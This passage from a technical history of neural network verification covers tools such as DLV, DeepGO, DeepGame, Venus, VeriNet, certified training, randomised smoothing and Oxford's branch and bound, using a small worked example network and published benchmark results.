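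These DLV experiments all ran on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, at a time when Reluplex was handling networks of 300 ReLUs. But Reluplex covered every input in its region, whereas DLV on VGG16 examined well under 1% of the values in one layer. In practice, DLV was closer to a systematic attack than to a complete verifier, and a better attack was available. On 500 MNIST images, DLV succeeded 98% of the time when it could change up to 450 values, while JSMA, a gradient-based attack that offers no guarantee, succeeded 99% of the time with smaller changes. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues published the code on GitHub as *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*.

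### Limiting how fast the output can change

DLV had no reliable method for determining how small a step had to be. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the same researchers could guarantee minimal steps in later papers by using a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most K times r.

In the example network, y changes by at most 2r if neither input moves by more than r. At (0, 0), y is 0. Neither input is more than 1 away from 0 anywhere in the region, so y is at most 2 throughout. This proves that y never exceeds 2.5 there, and it takes only one run of the network and no reasoning about which ReLUs are active.

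K is hard to determine. A simple layer-by-layer calculation gives 4 instead of 2, because each neuron's input can change by 2r and y adds two neurons together. With K = 4, the single run proves only that y is at most 4, which is no better than interval bounds. A grid of 16 points is enough to prove that y is at most 2.5, since y is at most 1.5 at the grid points, every input is within 0.25 of one, and 1.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.5. With ten inputs instead of two, the same spacing would need more than a million points.

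Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, place the points more economically. (Xiaowei Huang had moved to Liverpool by then.) Their tool, DeepGO, finds the lowest and highest values that an output can take in a region. With one input, the search for the lowest value goes as follows:

1. Run the network at both ends of the interval.
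2. From each known value, draw lines that fall away on either side with slope K. The output cannot go below these lines, which together look like the teeth of a saw.
3. Run the network at the lowest tip, which replaces that tooth with two shallower ones.
4. Stop when the lowest tip is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value found so far.

For several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. Each time it tries a value for the first input, it solves the whole problem for the remaining ones. The running time therefore depends much more on how many inputs can change than on how many neurons the network has. DeepGO also works with sigmoid, softmax and other layers that Reluplex could not handle, because they all have Lipschitz constants.

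Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and with Sherlock, a tool that alternates between integer programming and a gradient-based search, on six networks with two inputs each. On a single layer of 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds, Sherlock took almost eight minutes, and Reluplex timed out. On six layers with 250 neurons, DeepGO took 15 seconds and Sherlock nearly ten minutes. The times for Reluplex and Sherlock came from an earlier paper that used a more powerful computer, which makes DeepGO's lead more impressive. But two inputs is also the setting that favours DeepGO most. For tests on digit images, with networks of up to 19 layers, Ruan and colleagues shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and let only eight pixels vary. For one image of a 0, no change to those eight pixels could push the network's confidence below 74.36%, so its answer could not change.

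These results depend on K, which DeepGO estimates as it runs. It takes the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring points and multiplies it by a factor slightly above 1. Ruan and colleagues show that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the number of points grows without limit. But a real run stops after finitely many points and could miss a narrow spike between two of them. The "provable guarantee" is therefore conditional, because the method is sound up to its tolerance when K is known to be valid but may not be when K is estimated. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still uses the same nested search and estimate.

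### A game against the image

Games are familiar in probabilistic model checking, where one player may represent a controller and the other its environment. Kwiatkowska's 2018 conference talk, *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, presented game-based search alongside DLV and DeepGO. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) give the fullest account in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. Their tool is called DeepGame.

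The two players take turns. Player I chooses a feature, here a group of pixels, and Player II changes a pixel within it. Player II always looks for an adversarial example as close to the original image as possible. If Player I cooperates, the result of perfect play is the maximum safe radius, the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If Player I competes, the result shows whether some part of the image is robust to attack. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of a cat. Changing two pixels produces an adversarial example if the attacker can choose them freely, but an attacker confined to the grass has to change five.

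The game uses a grid of images, so its guarantee again depends on a Lipschitz constant. Suppose that at some grid point the top class scores g higher than the runner-up, and that the two scores can change by at most K1 and K2 per unit of distance. The lead then cannot disappear within a distance of g/(K1 + K2). If half the diagonal of a grid cell is no longer than this distance at every grid point, the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most half a diagonal further away than the true nearest one. This condition is hard to meet because some grid points may lie almost on the boundary between two classes, where g is close to zero, and a single such point requires the whole grid to be extremely fine.

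The older field also had standard ways to compute the value of a game, such as value iteration, which updates an estimate for every state until the estimates settle. These don't work here because even the small images in MNIST or CIFAR-10 give a game tree with roughly 1000^20 nodes. DeepGame instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, to find adversarial examples closer and closer to the original image. A second search works outwards from the original image to extend the distance proved safe.

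The distances found by the two searches should eventually meet, but in the published examples they are far apart. For one MNIST image of a 4, DeepGame found an adversarial example at a distance of 2.84 and proved safety only up to 0.012. Each step of the first search took minutes, while steps of the second could take hours.

A version of DeepGame without the guarantee did better as an attack. Across 1,000 MNIST images, it took an average of 4 seconds and changed 6 pixels, compared with 181 seconds and 13 pixels for DLV. Wu and colleagues also tried it on a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard photos. They took 500 images that the network did not classify as green and made it classify all of them as green by changing an average of about three of the 37,632 numbers in each image.

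### From yes-or-no proofs to tests and probabilities

Huang and Kwiatkowska also worked with Youcheng Sun, Daniel Kroening and others on concolic testing, which led to the tool DeepConcolic. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". A concolic tester runs the program on an actual input, finds behaviour that no test has triggered yet, and uses a solver to construct an input that triggers it.

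In the example network, a reasonable goal is to activate each neuron in at least one test. The input (−0.5, 0) leaves both inactive, because z1 and z2 are both −0.5. To activate neuron 1, the tester solves a linear problem to find a nearby input with z1 above 0, such as (−0.2, 0.3), and then does the same for neuron 2. Software engineers use similar coverage goals for ordinary code, where an untested branch may contain a bug. These goals are harder to justify for neural networks, since a neuron can be active in one test and still contribute to a wrong answer in another.

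At Liverpool, Huang's group went on to study reliability, meaning the probability that a network fails in actual use. This requires estimating how often each kind of input will occur and how often the network gets it wrong. Unlike local robustness, reliability therefore gives more weight to a failure on a common kind of road sign than to one on an image that a camera is unlikely to record.

Kwiatkowska's group has more recently worked on preimages. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs for which the network's output is in that set. In the example network, y is at most 1 exactly when x1 is at most 0.5 and x1 + |x2| is at most 1. These inputs make up 11/16 of the square, so if all inputs are equally likely, the probability that y is at most 1 is about 69%.

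Computing a preimage exactly takes too much computation for large networks, but a relaxation can find part of it. Planet's triangles gave y ≤ x1 + 2, which guarantees that y is at most 1 only when x1 is −1, a single edge of the square. If we split the square at x1 = 0, then z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 1 in the left half, and the triangles give y ≤ (2·x1 + 4)/3. This is at most 1 whenever x1 is at most −0.5, which covers a quarter of the whole square. So the probability that y is at most 1 is provably at least 25%, and further splits bring this bound closer to 69%. Such a bound is much more like the answers PRISM gives than DLV's "safe" or "unsafe", and it is still useful when the property is false for some inputs.

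### Imperial and the ReLU as a switch

Lomuscio and Maganti's *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) took the term "reachability" from model checking but its methods from operations research. It encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which a variable set to 0 or 1 records whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Solvers such as Gurobi, which the Imperial group used, can then search through the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

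Take an unstable neuron with input z, output d, and input bounds l and u. Its switch is a variable s that must be 0 or 1. Four constraints describe the neuron exactly:

- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ z
- d ≤ u·s
- d ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

If s is 1, the second and fourth constraints force d to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. If s is 0, the first and third force d to be 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. Stable neurons need no switch. The verifier adds constraints for the input region and the negation of the output condition, and any solution the solver finds is a counterexample.

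*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes Imperial's implementation, NSVerify, which replaces the separate bounds u and l with m and −m, where m is a single large number. The method is sound and complete only if m is large enough. With m = 0.5 in the example network, neither neuron's output could exceed 0.5, so the solver would wrongly report that y never exceeds 1.

If m is too large, the final answer will still be correct, but the solver may have to try far more combinations to find it. MILP solvers begin by letting every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. With the true bounds, this relaxation is the same triangle that Planet uses, so it limits y to 3 in the example network. With m = 100, it limits y only to 101.

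Other researchers had the same idea at about the same time. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) cites both the Imperial paper and the work of Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake at MIT, who built MIPVerify. Sherlock takes a similar approach. Imperial's next tool, Venus, was more distinctive.

### Venus and dependent neurons

Switches in a network are often related because neurons share inputs, but a general MILP solver treats them as unrelated until its calculations show otherwise. Suppose that x1 in the example network can only range from 0.5 to 1, while x2 still ranges from −1 to 1. Both z1 and z2 now range from −0.5 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. But z1 + z2 equals 2·x1, which is at least 1, so z1 and z2 cannot both be negative. This rules out one of the four combinations, the one in which both neurons are inactive.

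Venus looks for such dependencies and uses them in two ways, as Panagiotis Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). It can give Gurobi an extra constraint during the search, called a cut, which here would be s1 + s2 ≥ 1. It can also choose splits that leave subproblems needing fewer switches. If it splits on neuron 1, the inactive case makes neuron 2 active, which leaves no switches in that subproblem.

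One dependency of this kind removes a quarter of all combinations. If 40 unstable neurons formed 20 separate pairs, each with one such dependency, about 1.1 trillion combinations would shrink to about 3.5 billion. Dependencies can also connect layers. For instance, a later neuron with the input ReLU(z1) − 0.5 must be inactive whenever neuron 1 is inactive. The benefit depends on how many dependencies a network has and how much computation Venus needs to find them. Larger input regions probably have fewer dependencies, since they let the neurons vary more independently.

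*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* reports that Venus was more efficient than NSVerify. By 2021 Venus also computed its neuron bounds symbolically, choosing the relaxation of each ReLU to reduce the error in later layers. It was run on three benchmarks in that year's competition, including ACAS Xu and a set of fully connected MNIST networks, using CPUs and a Gurobi licence.

### VeriNet's symbolic bounds

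Patrick Henriksen and Lomuscio built VeriNet around bound propagation instead of MILP. König (2025) describes it in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* as combining symbolic intervals, a rule for splitting neurons and a gradient-based search for counterexamples.

Symbolic intervals keep some of the dependencies between neurons that plain intervals lose. They store a formula in terms of the inputs, plus an allowance for the error that each ReLU introduces. In the example network, ReLU(z1) can be written as z1/2 + e1, and ReLU(z2) as z2/2 + e2, with e1 and e2 each between 0 and 1. Adding the two gives y = (z1 + z2)/2 + e1 + e2, which simplifies to x1 + e1 + e2 because the x2 terms cancel. The upper bound on y is then 3, the same as with Planet's triangles.

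The formula also helps in choosing which neuron to split. VeriNet ranks neurons by their influence on the output bounds. Here e1 and e2 can each contribute at most 1, so the two neurons are equally good choices. If the output were 3·ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), the error from neuron 1 could contribute as much as 3, and splitting it first would make sense. Ranking neurons this way takes less computation than trying every split, but it can be inaccurate for a neuron whose split would also tighten the bounds of many others.

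VeriNet handles sigmoid and tanh networks as well as ReLU ones, because symbolic bounds need only straight lines above and below a curve. König tested it and seven other verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each and allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.012. VeriNet was the only one of the five CPU tools that could process tanh networks. On MNIST it solved 556 of the 600 tanh problems, while the two GPU tools that supported tanh solved 319 between them. But on CIFAR-10 it solved none of the 600, while the GPU tools solved 497.

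Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools for 2026, none of them from Oxford, Liverpool or Imperial. The only British entry, Bright from the University of Kent, came seventh. Lomuscio has founded a company, Safe Intelligence. Tools from other groups, including the 2026 winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, still use the MILP encoding.

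## Robustness certificates from convex relaxations at CMU, Stanford and DeepMind, from 2017

From late 2017, machine-learning researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and Stanford, and soon others at DeepMind, tried to train networks whose robustness would be easy to prove. The solver and model-checking groups had instead taken a trained network as given and tried to prove properties of it.

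### Why the certificate had to be fast

In 2017, few defences against adversarial examples lasted long. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) recall that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to one conference before the reviewers had finished. A proof would end this arms race because it covers every attack within the allowed distance, including those not yet invented.

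The main practical defence was adversarial training, which attacks each training image and trains the network on the altered version. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain its weakness in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. An attack may miss the worst input, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss. Because training minimises this estimate, it may produce weights that defeat the attack without making the network robust. A relaxation instead overestimates the loss when it is loose, so training tends to avoid weights that make it loose.

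An exact verifier would find the true worst case, but it could take hours for one image, even on a network with a few hundred neurons. Wong and Kolter went through MNIST's 60,000 training images 100 times, which would take almost 700 years at an hour per image.

Both groups therefore accepted a certificate that might fail to prove true properties. They counted an image as an error if they could not prove that its correct label was robust. The certified error is the share of test images counted this way, and it is an upper bound on the error rate that any attack within the allowed distance can cause on the test set.

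### The triangle relaxation

Wong and Kolter's method starts from the same triangle that Planet uses. An unstable neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Linear programming requires a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a set that contains this graph must also contain the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). This line rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its height at z is u(z − l)/(u − l). It forms the upper side of Planet's triangle, and the graph forms the other two sides, so the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

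The triangle's area is −ul/2, so tighter bounds on z make it smaller. It disappears when either bound reaches 0, because the neuron is then stable.

In the example network, the triangles alone gave y ≤ x1 + 2, and so an upper bound of 3, which is too loose to prove that y is at most 2.5. The triangles are imprecise at the input (1, 0), where both ReLUs output 1 but the upper side of each triangle, 0.5z + 1, allows 1.5.

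### Wong and Kolter's backward pass

Finding the best bound that the triangles allow means solving a linear program. Solving one for every training image and every wrong class would take far too long, so Wong and Kolter used duality. A linear program that maximizes a quantity has a dual program, and every valid solution of the dual gives an upper bound on that maximum. A reasonable guess at the dual solution is therefore enough for a certificate.

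They showed that the dual has the form of a network much like the one that backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients, runs through from output to input. On the example network, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start at y. Both ReLUs feed into it with a weight of 1, so each gets the coefficient 1.
2. At each unstable neuron, multiply the coefficient by the slope of the triangle's upper line, which is 0.5, and add the line's height at z = 0, which is 1, to a running total. The total is now 2.
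3. Pass the coefficients back through the first layer. x1 gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and x2 gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
4. Since x1 is at most 1, the inputs add at most 1 to the total. The bound is 3.

Here one backward pass finds the best bound that the triangles allow, but this is not always true of deeper networks. When a ReLU's coefficient is negative, the calculation needs a lower line instead of an upper one, and any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is valid. Wong and Kolter always use the slope of the upper line, while alpha-beta-CROWN later optimised the slope.

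The method also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and it computes them layer by layer in the same way. This is the slowest part, because it takes one pass for each number in the input and another for each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter called it completely infeasible for ImageNet, whose photos usually have about 150,000 numbers each.

These steps are differentiable, so gradient descent can change the weights to improve the bound. Wong and Kolter trained on the loss for the worst class scores that the bound allows, instead of the ordinary loss. The table gives their results. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in repeated small steps.

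| Data | Largest change per input | Ordinary error after standard training | Ordinary error after certified training | Error under attack after certified training | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity recognition | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
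| SVHN house numbers | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

On MNIST, the same attack raised the error of the network with standard training to 81.68%, and the certificate gave no guarantee for it. But certified training more than doubled the ordinary error on Fashion-MNIST, and on MNIST it took about five hours on one GPU and used between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as standard training.

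### DeepMind's prices

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, derived a bound that works for any activation function. They let a solution break the network's equations, but put a price on each violation. In the example network, with the same price p on the equations for z1 and z2, they would maximise:

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) + p(x1 + x2 − z1) + p(x1 − x2 − z2)

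Each variable can now take any value within its own bounds. The real network satisfies both equations, so the terms multiplied by p are 0 for it, and the maximum of this expression is at least the true maximum of y. The expression splits into three parts that are easy to maximise separately: ReLU(z1) − p·z1, ReLU(z2) − p·z2 and 2p·x1.

- With p = 0, the parts reach 2, 2 and 0, which gives the interval bound of 4.
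- With p = 0.5, they reach 1, 1 and 1, which gives 3.
- With p = 1, they reach 2, 2 and 2, which gives 6.

All three bounds are valid, so a user can stop adjusting the Lagrange multipliers at any time and keep the best bound so far. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the best multipliers give the same bound as Planet's linear program. For sigmoid or tanh networks, only the one-variable optimization problem for each neuron changes.

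They allowed 300 seconds per problem and reported their certified errors only in plots. On image classifiers with smooth activation functions, the bounds were nearly tight for changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. They believed their CIFAR-10 bounds were the first non-trivial ones, although they described that network's quality as rather poor. They also tested a classifier that predicts each day whether a GitHub repository will pass 40 commits within 250 days, and bounded how often its prediction could switch if someone altered the inputs by up to 3%.

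DeepMind's *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) then brought the same kind of bound into training.

### Stanford's semidefinite certificates

Raghunathan and colleagues' first certificate puts an upper bound on how steeply the margin between two classes can change anywhere in the region. In a network with one hidden layer, the steepness depends on which neurons are active, so they maximise it over all combinations, including ones that no input produces. This problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. They adapted a well-known approximation for MAXCUT based on semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices without negative eigenvalues.

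Its dual requires only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is fast enough to compute during training. The steepness limit is also the same for every image, so each pair of classes needs only one. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with an ordinary error of 4.2% and a certified error of 35% for changes of up to 0.1. Wong and Kolter's certified error of 5.82% was much lower, probably because their method also handled deeper, convolutional networks. On networks as small as Stanford's, Wong and Kolter got a lower certified error but a higher ordinary error.

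The second Stanford certificate, from *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), works for networks with any number of layers. It describes a ReLU with input z and output d exactly, using the constraints d ≥ 0, d ≥ z and d(d − z) = 0, the last of which forces d to be either 0 or z. The relaxation replaces every number with a vector and every product with a dot product. One vector of length 1 stands for the number 1, and the value of any other vector is its dot product with that one. If all the vectors lie along a single line, they behave like ordinary numbers. Letting them point in other directions makes the problem convex.

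Raghunathan and colleagues use the example network to compare this relaxation with the triangles. Its bound can be worked out by hand:

1. Each input lies between −1 and 1, so its arrow has a length of at most 1.
2. The equation d(d − z) = 0 puts the tip of d on a sphere that has z as a diameter. The value of d is therefore at most half the sum of z's value and z's length.
3. Adding this up for both neurons, y is at most x1 plus half the combined length of z1 and z2.
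4. The arrows for z1 and z2 are the sum and difference of the input arrows, so their squared lengths add up to at most 4. Their combined length is then at most 2√2.

So y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which proves the property. The triangles constrain the two neurons separately for any given input, but here the arrow for z1 can be long only if the arrow for z2 is short.

This also made a large difference on MNIST. The table shows the share of 1,000 test images that each certificate failed to prove robust to changes of up to 0.1, with the error under a PGD attack for comparison.

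| Network trained with | PGD attack | Second semidefinite certificate | Triangles | First Stanford certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Stanford certificate | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Adversarial training | 9% | 18% | 100% | Not applicable |

The two older certificates were useful only on networks trained for them. The triangle relaxation is exact for stable neurons, and a typical input left only 20% of the neurons unstable in Wong and Kolter's network, compared with 75% in the first Stanford network. The 100% figure for adversarial training is higher than it had to be, because the triangle relaxation there relied on interval bounds for the hidden neurons. But the new certificate was far too slow to train with, taking about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with five minutes for the triangle relaxation.

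### Training with interval bounds

DeepMind's next result favoured interval bounds, the crudest method. These bounds are often very loose, but computing them takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that a suitable loss and a carefully tuned training schedule let a network adapt until its interval bounds became tight. They reported better verified accuracy than more sophisticated methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They also trained what was then the largest network with a non-trivial guarantee, using a reduced-size version of ImageNet.

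A change to the example network shows how this can work. Let z1 be x1 + w·x2 and z2 be x1 − w·x2, where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that training can adjust. The interval bound on y is 2 + 2w, while the true maximum is 2 for every such w. Lowering w from 1 to 0 reduces the bound from 4 to 2, the true maximum. But when w is 0, the output no longer depends on x2, which may be part of the reason certified training tends to increase ordinary error.

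### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that, for the most part, better algorithms would not make the many fast relaxations available by then tight on arbitrary networks. They studied methods that replace each activation separately with a convex set, based on a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. These include interval bounds, Wong and Kolter's method, DeepMind's dual method and CROWN.

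They proved that the dual methods cannot give tighter bounds than the best relaxation of this kind. For ReLU networks, that is the triangle linear program with the tightest neuron bounds that the same relaxation can provide. In the example network, its upper bound on y is 3, so no method in the family can prove that y is at most 2.5. Planet proved this by assuming that y was at least 2.5 and using that assumption to tighten the neuron bounds, whereas these methods compute the neuron bounds forwards from the input.

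Salman and colleagues measured how close the theoretical limit comes to the exact answer in practice. They solved two linear programs for each hidden neuron, one for each bound, and more for the output. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. They compared the results with those of an exact MILP verifier, which was limited to an hour per problem and did not always finish. The table shows three of the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

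| Training | Largest change | True error under the worst attack | Best certified error from triangles | Wong and Kolter's certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, solving the triangle program exactly lowered the certified error by about 10 percentage points. At least another 27 points came from the triangle relaxation itself, so no better algorithm for solving it could remove them. The barrier hardly mattered for the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier need not stop certified training, citing DeepMind's success with interval bounds.

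Exact verifiers and branch and bound get around the barrier by splitting unstable neurons into cases. Semidefinite certificates and ETH Zurich's multi-neuron relaxations do so by constraining the neurons in a layer jointly. The extra precision usually takes more computation, and for a single ReLU considered alone, the triangle relaxation is tighter than Stanford's second semidefinite relaxation.

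*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats neurons one at a time but relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Its fast algorithm proved more than the best possible triangle method could. In the example network, x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. The triangle misses this bound because it uses only the sum x1 + x2, not how much each input contributed.

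### Randomised smoothing

Researchers at CMU also turned to randomised smoothing, because it needs no bounds on the neurons and so works on networks far too large for Wong and Kolter's method. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. If one class wins with a high enough probability, a small shift of the original image cannot change the result. For example, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, a class that wins at least 84% of the time is safe for any shift of length up to 0.5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of this guarantee and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for shifts up to that length. The guarantee differs from a verifier's in three ways. It applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original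 network, it holds only with high probability because the winning probability is estimated from samples, and it covers changes limited by their total (Euclidean) length instead of by the change to each pixel. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a typical ImageNet photo would move each pixel value by only about a third of a brightness step. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other shapes of region and several negative results about smoothing.

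### What became of the methods

None of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition comes from CMU, Stanford or DeepMind. CMU published its code for certified training and smoothing on GitHub, and Stanford put its semidefinite code on CodaLab, a site for reproducible experiments. DeepMind collected implementations of several verification methods in a library called jax_verify.

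The methods have lasted better than the groups' own tools. Salman and colleagues show that Wong and Kolter's bound becomes CROWN if the slope of the lower line is adapted to each neuron, and alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, builds on CROWN. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* shows that interval bounds are still used for certified training. The 2026 competition also had a benchmark named "challenging certified training", which suggests that networks trained to be provably robust can still be hard to verify.

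## Oxford's OVAL group and branch and bound, from 2017

The OVAL (Optimisation for Vision and Learning) group at Oxford came to verification from computer vision and the optimisation methods behind it. M. Pawan Kumar led the group, and Rudy Bunel, Jingyue Lu, Alessandro De Palma and Philip Torr wrote much of its work on verifiers. The group had close links with DeepMind. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind co-wrote its first verification paper, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, who had developed DeepMind's method of attaching Lagrange multipliers to a network's equations, joined the work in 2020.

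Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several seemingly different exact verifiers available by late 2017 were all versions of branch and bound, a method that optimisation researchers had used since 1960.

### One loop and three choices

Branch and bound looks for the lowest or highest value of a function, so Bunel and colleagues add layers to the end of the network that turn the property into a condition on a single number. For "y is at most 2.5", one extra layer could output 2.5 − y, and the property holds if this never goes below 0. Further layers can express conditions joined by "and" or "or", which Reluplex had to split into separate queries.

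For the example network it is simpler to keep y and look for its highest value. The search keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole input region, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and split it into smaller cases.
2. Use a relaxation to compute a limit that y cannot exceed in each new case.
3. Run the network on some input from the case. If y is above 2.5, stop and report a counterexample.
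4. Close the case if its limit is 2.5 or less. Otherwise, add it to the list.

The property is proved when the list is empty. A tool's designer chooses which case to take next, how to split it and how to compute the limit. The table shows these choices for Reluplex, for Planet and for BaBSB, the best of the new methods in the 2017 paper.

| | Reluplex | Planet | BaBSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next case | No known priority | No priority | The case with the worst bound |
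| Split | A ReLU that has needed too many repairs | A ReLU, with no rule for which | The input range whose halving seems to help most |
| Bound | Each ReLU output is at least 0, at least its input and at most u | Triangles | Triangles, rebuilt for every case |
| Search for a counterexample | Repairs | None until every neuron is fixed | Random inputs |

Reluplex's constraints are looser than Planet's. In the example network, they limit each ReLU's output only to 2, so the bound on y is 4 instead of 3.

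The mapping leaves out conflict analysis, which both older tools use but is not part of plain branch and bound. The 2017 paper also uses a MILP encoding as a baseline, without breaking down the MILP verifiers in this way. The claim still fits them because MILP solvers use branch and bound internally, and *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) explicitly includes them.

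### The example network, case by case

With triangles as the bounding method and splits on ReLUs, the proof that y is at most 2.5 needs two splits.

| Case | What the relaxation gives | Limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | y ≤ x1 + 2 | 3 | Split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | y = ReLU(z2) | 2 | Closed |
| z1 ≥ 0 | y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | y = z1 | 2 | Closed |
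| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1 | 2 | Closed |

Splitting on z1 does not help in the case where z1 is at least 0. The relaxation reaches its limit of 3 at x1 = x2 = 1, where z2 is 0 and the real ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle for neuron 2 still allows 1. The second split removes that triangle. Three closed cases cover the whole region, so the property is proved. The search needed three cases instead of four because it did not have to split on neuron 2 in the case where neuron 1 is inactive.

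The search can also split the inputs. If x1 is at most 0, rebuilding the triangles for the smaller region gives a limit of about 1.33. If x1 is at least 0, the limit is about 2.67, so the search splits this half again at x1 = 0.5, which gives limits of 1.8 and 2.4 and again makes three closed cases. The search must rebuild the triangles here because the original ones give y ≤ x1 + 2. With those, the case containing x1 = 1 would keep its limit of 3 however often the search halved the range of x1.

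### The 2017 comparison

Bunel and colleagues tested the methods on Ehlers' 500 vehicle-collision problems, 188 ACAS Xu properties and 27 new problems based on MNIST digits, with a limit of two hours per problem on one processor core. Most tools solved every collision problem within about 10 seconds. Reluplex, the best of the older methods on ACAS Xu, solved 79.26% of the properties within two hours. BaBSB solved 98.40% within one hour and matched Reluplex's share in about a hundredth of the time. No method solved more than half of the new digit problems.

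BaBSB did this despite being very slow on each case, because it needed far fewer cases. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu properties, it averaged 1.81 seconds per case, against 0.30 seconds for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet. Part of the reduction in cases came from rebuilding the triangles for every case. A variant that did this, but otherwise split ReLUs and used triangles just like Planet, did much better than Planet. Most of the rest came from how BaBSB chooses which input to split. It tries halving each input range, bounds both halves with Wong and Kolter's fast method, and picks the input for which the worse half has the best bound. This reduced the number of cases about tenfold compared with always halving the longest range.

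The comparison was not entirely fair to the older tools. Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, a free linear programming solver, while the Oxford methods used Gurobi, which may be faster. The journal version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, includes this caveat. The choice of solver probably doesn't explain a hundredfold difference, given how much the number of cases fell.

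### Choosing which neuron to split

An MNIST image has 784 inputs, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network, so trying every input is slow and halving the range of one pixel changes little. The journal version therefore introduced BaBSR, which splits ReLUs and scores all of them with a single backward pass. The score is mainly an estimate of how much a neuron's relaxation adds to the bound. In the example network, the upper line of each triangle adds 1 to the bound, so both neurons score 1.

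This estimate can be wrong. Making neuron 1 active removes the 1 that its upper line adds, but it also raises the neuron's slope from 0.5 to 1. That increases the inputs' contribution from 1 to 2, so the bound stays at 3. BaBSR ignores this effect on earlier layers because calculating it would take extra passes for every neuron.

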